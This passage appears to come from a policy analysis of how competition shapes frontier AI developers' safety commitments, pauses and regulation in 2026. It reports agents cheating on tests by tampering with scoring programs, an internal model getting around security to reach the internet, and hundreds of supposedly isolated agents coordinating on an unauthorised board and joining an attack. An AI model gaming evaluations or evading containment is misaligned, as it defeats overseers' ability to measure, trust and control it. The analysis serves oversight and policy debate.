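1. confirm that the risks have really changed;
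2. say publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can hold OpenAI to it. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model offering the same help may add little risk, and a third even less. Each company could then lower its safeguards and truthfully report a small effect. The "more protective" condition also sets a very low minimum if it means better than the careless rival.

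Fortune reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an AI safety forum, argues more broadly that the framework commits OpenAI to little, partly because it doesn't specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may have changed.

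Anthropic's change was larger. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that approach and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

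Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for biological and chemical weapons. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its current protections and expects to meet the industry standard. These include automated filters, access controls and rewards for people who find ways around them. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, Anthropic plans at least the same protections over a wider range of uses. Its industry standard for these models would probably also require security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers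 from stealing them, and Anthropic doesn't say it expects to meet that standard.

The policy also became stronger in some respects. Anthropic now has to publish reports on the risks of its models, and an update in April gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve outside reviewers. These measures help outsiders notice danger, but they don't commit Anthropic to stopping in response to it.

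Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This is the most direct evidence that rivalry has weakened a safety rule, but it isn't conclusive, because a company that finds a promise inconvenient has good reason to blame its competitors. Anthropic also says that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, a problem it would have had even without rivals.

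Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now trust no developer's promises. This matters for cooperation because, in the payoff example, a developer that no longer believes its rivals' promises has a reason to hurry, even if it would have preferred everyone to be careful.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others continue without strong protections. Nineteen days later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which had weak safeguards but trailed the best American models in cyber skills. A developer could reasonably argue either way about whether Kimi K3 was dangerous enough to count as an example of that situation. Developers make this judgment themselves, and they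 would benefit from looser rules.

### Do the best-selling developers have the best safety results?

The two main comparisons measure different things. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F using 37 indicators in six areas, based on public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for security and safety, measures how models behave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work.

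The table sets both results beside Menlo's September 2026 estimates of each company's share of American API spending.

| Developer | Share of API spending | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 55% | 1st, C+ (2.66 out of 4) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 31% | 2nd, C (2.28) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 9% | 3rd, C (2.01) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
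| Meta | 5% at most | 4th | – |
| SpaceXAI | 5% at most | 7th, F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The numerical grades are from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The cheating rates for Fable and Grok are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's results.

The index ranks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on safety in the same order as their sales, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Gray Swan's results swap OpenAI and Anthropic but otherwise give the same order, and a match at least that close would happen by chance one time in six.

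This doesn't show that customers reward safety. Richer companies can afford more safety researchers, and the index gives credit for publishing policies, which big companies have more staff to write. But money doesn't guarantee a good grade. Z.ai ranks above SpaceXAI, although it probably had only about a tenth of SpaceXAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Small differences in the index's scores are uncertain. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, and OpenAI would have come first if three of the seven experts had graded it one letter higher throughout. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed. The index's evidence also ends on June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face and before any model in the table was released. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition.

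Ranking first in the index is also a modest achievement, because no company scored above C− for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

Gray Swan's test has newer results, but it is narrow. It averages 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Fable 5.2's 4.1% could come from rare cheating in many scenarios or constant cheating in one. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same score as Fable, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between Grok and the leaders, but the order of OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain.

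The ranking changes for other risks. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. However, Neon's safeguards failed against 5.7% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons, and Astra's failed against 1.4%.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the industry. It funds its public tests itself but sells private ones to developers. OpenAI appointed Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter to its board in 2024, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation of OpenAI's first place.

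Results can differ more within a company than between companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Neon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, cheated in 14.1%, over three times as often as Opus 5.5, which came out in the autumn. Anthropic was releasing models very quickly in that period, so behaviour on this test can improve during fast competition.

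In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its own capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspect training methods are responsible. Developers can therefore reduce cheating without giving up capability, and public results give them a commercial reason to do so. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train for them.

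### Less time for testing

The time available for testing before release has probably shrunk. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra for at least three months less than GPT-4 before releasing it, and released new flagships about twice as often in 2026 as in 2025. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

A shorter review can still include more tests. To have a 95% chance of catching something a model does once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs. With enough chips working in parallel, those might take only a day. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by more detailed reviews. The Future of Life Institute's experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it runs a broad set of tests and works with varied outside testers.

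The human work in testing is harder to speed up. A biology expert may need weeks to find out whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Cheating adds to this work, because a model that finds the answer online can appear to have solved a difficult task. Someone has to check the test records, or use another AI to check them, before relying on the score.

Developers could keep up with frequent releases by testing less often instead of faster. Anthropic suggests that one safety analysis could cover a broad group of models. This saves a lot of repeated work when a new model is a small update, but it could miss a dangerous change if training methods are substantially different. Shorter intervals between releases are therefore a reason to check whether testing has weakened, but they don't prove that it has.

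### Chinese developers and downloadable weights

Chinese developers have promised less in public than American ones. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety framework, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that included publishing one. The Future of Life Institute still credits Z.ai with being more open than other Chinese developers and with some work on the risks of using its models in-house. The institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely to Chinese regulation, though DeepSeek is subject to the same regulation and received an F. It didn't grade Moonshot, which makes the best Chinese model.

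A framework would give a developer less control over an open-weight model than over one it runs itself. A developer that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model answers, and find and close suspicious accounts. If someone gets around these protections, the developer can fix the problem for everyone.

Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters, and the developer can't see what they are doing or close their account. They can also train the model on examples of answers to forbidden requests until it stops refusing. A licence can prohibit this, but a person planning a crime is unlikely to obey it. The developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers a danger.

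An open-weight developer's best opportunity to prevent harm is before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model can do with its refusals removed, and keep the weights private if the model is too dangerous. Any of these steps may make the model less useful or delay its release, so a close race discourages them.

Safeguards on closed models are useful even though open-weight models are available, because open-weight models are still months behind. The safeguards can keep a leading closed model's most dangerous abilities from the public for a while, and software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses. A rival's careless release removes that benefit only for abilities that the rival's model has.

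The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs. They cheated more often than the leading closed models but less often than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are also closed, so open weights don't explain why some agents cheat, either.

### What a legal minimum changes

A law can reduce the advantage of being careless by setting the same minimum safety level for every competitor. In the race model, this could help even a developer that already wants to do more than the law requires. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 1, so without the law it would choose a safety level of 0.2. If the law requires at least 0.5 from both teams, the follower can't go lower, and the leader can choose almost 0.7 and still win.

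The result is different if the law covers only the leader. With a minimum of 0.35, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.15, less safe than the 0.2 the leader would have chosen without any law. With a minimum of 0.5, the follower would win with just under 0.3. A one-sided law can therefore make the outcome safer or more dangerous, but the leader loses in both examples. Anthropic makes a similar point in its policy when it asks countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

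Existing laws mostly require developers to assess risks and explain their precautions. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, including foreign developers that offer models in the EU, to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI (2026) says in announcing its governance framework that the document describes how the company meets these requirements, and that some of its internal practices go further than the law.

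California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. If skipping a required test would earn a company an extra $500 million, even a $2 billion fine would deter it only if the chance of having to pay were above about one in four.

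Publishing a framework may matter more than the fine, because customers, investors and courts can compare a company's conduct with its own rules. But a company that can be punished for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Along with competition, this could partly explain the weaker pledges of 2026. It does not explain OpenAI's clause well, because the clause appeared five months before California's governor signed the state's law.

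The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. A law can get these companies to write a framework, but a company under pressure from rivals can still choose lenient thresholds unless the law or an outside body sets them.

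The rules also cover public releases better than use inside a company. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely. Developers increasingly rely on their own models for research, so they have a strong competitive reason to give staff a new model as soon as it works.

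## Judging whether a developer can slow down while rivals continue

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work in 2026. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost customers as a result. It is too early to tell for Anthropic, which announced its main delay on November 30. All the stoppages so far have been short or partial, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would lose in a long one.

### What the two companies stopped

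| Case | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Some reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 | Work on later models |
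| Anthropic, next generation | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Other research, sales of current models |
| Anthropic, general release | Wide release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Sales of current models |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | The same research with older models |

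OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to such a board, and noticed it only after the break-in.

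OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored those tasks one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while it improved isolation and monitoring. That pause had apparently ended by the time OpenAI announced it on August 18, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

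OpenAI's second reason for caution was Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the warning, on September 3.

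In August, Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in pausing. It said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the September pause began after an internal OpenAI model got around security measures and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI gives the timing of the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

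Also on September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is the year's clearest case of a developer stopping a product over test results, because OpenAI had already built the model and planned its release.

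Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company delayed its next model to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay didn't follow an incident. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and its hold on general releases has already delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

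### What slowing down has cost

OpenAI's sales rose during its pauses. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one, and its business sales doubled. The share of Ramp's clients paying OpenAI rose from 39.7% in July to 40.6% in October. On September 11, OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for Astra, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

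In Ramp's sample, OpenAI's weekly token sales fell 14% after late September, which suggests the opposite, but its sales for October as a whole rose slightly.

Customers buy finished models, so a training pause should hurt sales mainly by delaying the next model. GPT-6 Astra arrived 56 days after OpenAI's previous flagship, close to the company's average gap for the year. GPT-6.2 Astra took 75 days, and the September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 may explain some of the extra time. But OpenAI had taken about as long in the spring without announcing any pause.

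OpenAI might have led the Artificial Analysis index for a few weeks if it had released GPT-6.1 instead of shelving it. In late October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 59. GPT-6.2 later scored five points higher than Astra. Half that gain would have put GPT-6.1 at 59.5, narrowly ahead until Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 with a score of 65.

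The cost in computing was probably modest too. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. If half of that goes to research, leaving every research chip idle for the 11 days of the September pause would have wasted about $750 million. The true figure should be much lower, because the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

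Permanent precautions could slow a developer down more than temporary pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the inference being monitored. If the same overhead applied to everything the company runs, it would need 20% more compute to do the same work. If OpenAI's compute capacity triples every year, it grows by that much in about two months.

Suppliers still wanted OpenAI's business after the pauses, since it signed its six-year contract for AMD chips in November. There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic yet. It raised $81 billion in its stock-market listing on November 19, according to Ortutay, but that was 11 days before it announced the delay. Investors did know that Amodei favoured slowing down, because he had argued for it in September. Adoption and revenue figures for December won't show the delay's effect either, since the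 model would not have been on sale by then even without the delay.

A developer that slows down could eventually lose a lot. According to a passage that Willison (2026) published in June, developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. The models that led the Artificial Analysis index in 2026 stayed in first place for about a month on average, so a model released six weeks late could miss its entire time in first place. At its recent rate of improvement, OpenAI's flagship gains nearly three points on that index in six weeks, which is about the size of Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

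### Why six weeks shrinks to two or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its model probably slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

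Amodei is comparing Anthropic's next model, which may well be six weeks late, with its rivals' models. The AI Futures Project is instead asking when AI will become dangerous, which depends on research that Anthropic hasn't stopped. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, improve existing models through reinforcement learning, and start the January run with better methods than they had in November.

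A simplified calculation, which is not the AI Futures Project's own, shows how much this matters. Suppose the delayed model would let Anthropic's researchers work 6% faster than the current one does. If it arrived 42 days late, they would lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would lose them 21 days of work, which they could make up in 14 days at the faster pace.

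The result therefore depends on how much better the new model would be for research than Anthropic's current one, and on the assumption that the dangerous capability is further off than the next model. If the next model were the first dangerous one, the delay would be close to six weeks, minus whatever time the better methods saved. If a rival were about to reach the same capability, Anthropic's delay wouldn't postpone its arrival.

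*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. The forecast is based partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI helps research less than the forecasters think, Anthropic loses even less research time by doing without the new model. But progress would then depend more on large training runs, which Anthropic has delayed.

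Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The table shows how long each rule would delay three milestones if developers followed it the whole time AI was speeding up its own development.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI that does nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
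|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its agreement with Lifland isn't independent support. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

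Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of up to 14 days per Claude generation hopelessly short. Even on Häggström's optimistic assumption that the most worrying capability levels are six generations away, the waits would total at most 84 days, and the modelling suggests that much of that time wouldn't result in delay. Lifland views the experiment more favourably, partly because it gives Anthropic practice with a method it could later use for longer.

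### Why Anthropic thinks it worthwhile

The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later danger arrives, while Anthropic's main stated purpose is to be better prepared for it. If 100 people move to safety and security work for six weeks, they complete about 11.5 person-years of work before the next pretraining run starts. Security work is especially useful before training because the new model's weights don't yet exist to be stolen. Amodei reports, according to Constantin, that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the count doesn't show how serious they were.

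Anthropic also hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices, a strategy Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new staff who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that although a company has more influence when it leads, a careful company in the lead also pushes the whole field forward.

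So far, rivals have responded to the delay with proposals. On the day Amodei published the essay, OpenAI called for shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal suggests the two companies see the problem similarly, but it didn't slow OpenAI's training.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies regulate themselves and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed everyone equally would help the leader stay ahead. The six-week delay is harder to explain that way, because it applies only to Anthropic and gives its rivals time to catch up.

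### How rivals could slow down together

Many of the developers' employees doubt that one company can do enough alone. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI replied that the world might need to slow frontier development at some point. OpenAI announced its first pause within weeks.

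A joint slowdown needs a rule that every participant can apply the same way. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and thresholds that developers may cross only after showing their safeguards are good enough. It would identify the thresholds partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

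For this proposal to work, companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text and use other tests for abilities that come from post-training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open what the first threshold is and how to pass it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

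Each company would then need to know that the others were keeping to the rule. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power use, but that wouldn't reveal a secret training run, which might need only a small part of a developer's chips. A company that stopped training could also use the same chips to serve customers, so its power use might not fall. An inspector would have to see which programs the chips were running, which models staff were using, and for what purpose.

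Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to accept them. They could check whether a developer is observing a waiting period by looking at its internal records of model use, though a company might still hide work from them or dispute whether an experiment counted as capabilities research. Governments could also develop technical checks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, an American research organisation, recommends that the United States build technology to verify possible agreements.

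### The limits set by competition law

According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Such a deal could be illegal. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement to hold back better products resembles one to limit supply.

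A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence under competition law if developers agree to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made products worse for the public and a safety pause might make them better, but in both cases rivals agree to limit technical development.

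The law allows some less restrictive cooperation. Developers can usually share safety research and help write technical standards, as long as they don't use this work to fix prices or divide up customers. EU law can also exempt an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, if its restrictions are no greater than necessary. A company may stop on its own and publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. In the United States, competitors may jointly ask the government to impose the same rule on all of them.

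### What governments could do

A legal requirement avoids most of the competition-law problem and binds companies that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. States could set stricter rules in most areas. The AI Futures Project believes the American government could make companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation", though it thinks preparation would help.

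The AI Futures Project also prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research to a rule based on safety evidence. Such a rule requires someone to judge whether a model is safe, which the forecasters regard as very difficult at present. A cap is easier to define, but someone would have to check how much compute goes into research, and companies could disguise research compute as compute for serving customers. Better algorithms would also let them do more with the permitted amount.

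On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would make a later slowdown easier to verify. But none of these four commitments would in itself require a developer to stop training, and countries haven't yet agreed to any of them.

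### Companies outside an agreement

The strongest objection to a slowdown is that developers who ignore it would gain. Anthropic used this argument in February when it retreated from its pledge to pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The harm depends on who gains. If Anthropic falls behind OpenAI for six weeks, the new leader is a company with similar safety grades. It would be worse if the lead passed to a developer with few safeguards, or to one that released dangerous weights for anyone to download.

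American developers could probably delay briefly without losing their lead over Chinese developers. CAISI's estimates put Chinese models about six to eight months behind American ones. If every American developer stopped for six weeks and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would shrink to about four and a half months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more generally that safety rules cost too little to matter much compared with America's large lead in compute.

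That reply doesn't work for the slowdown Amodei wanted in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even one year is longer than the estimated American lead. Chinese developers might slow down too if they had fewer American methods to copy, and Amodei also wants to maintain export controls on chips. But he rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

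Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei also wants talks with China but is much more confident that careful companies can make AI safe while still building it.

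Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while leaving current AI applications available. Because neither government trusts the other, the plan depends heavily on verification. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, and smuggling and overseas chip rentals already make it hard to tell how many chips Chinese developers use.
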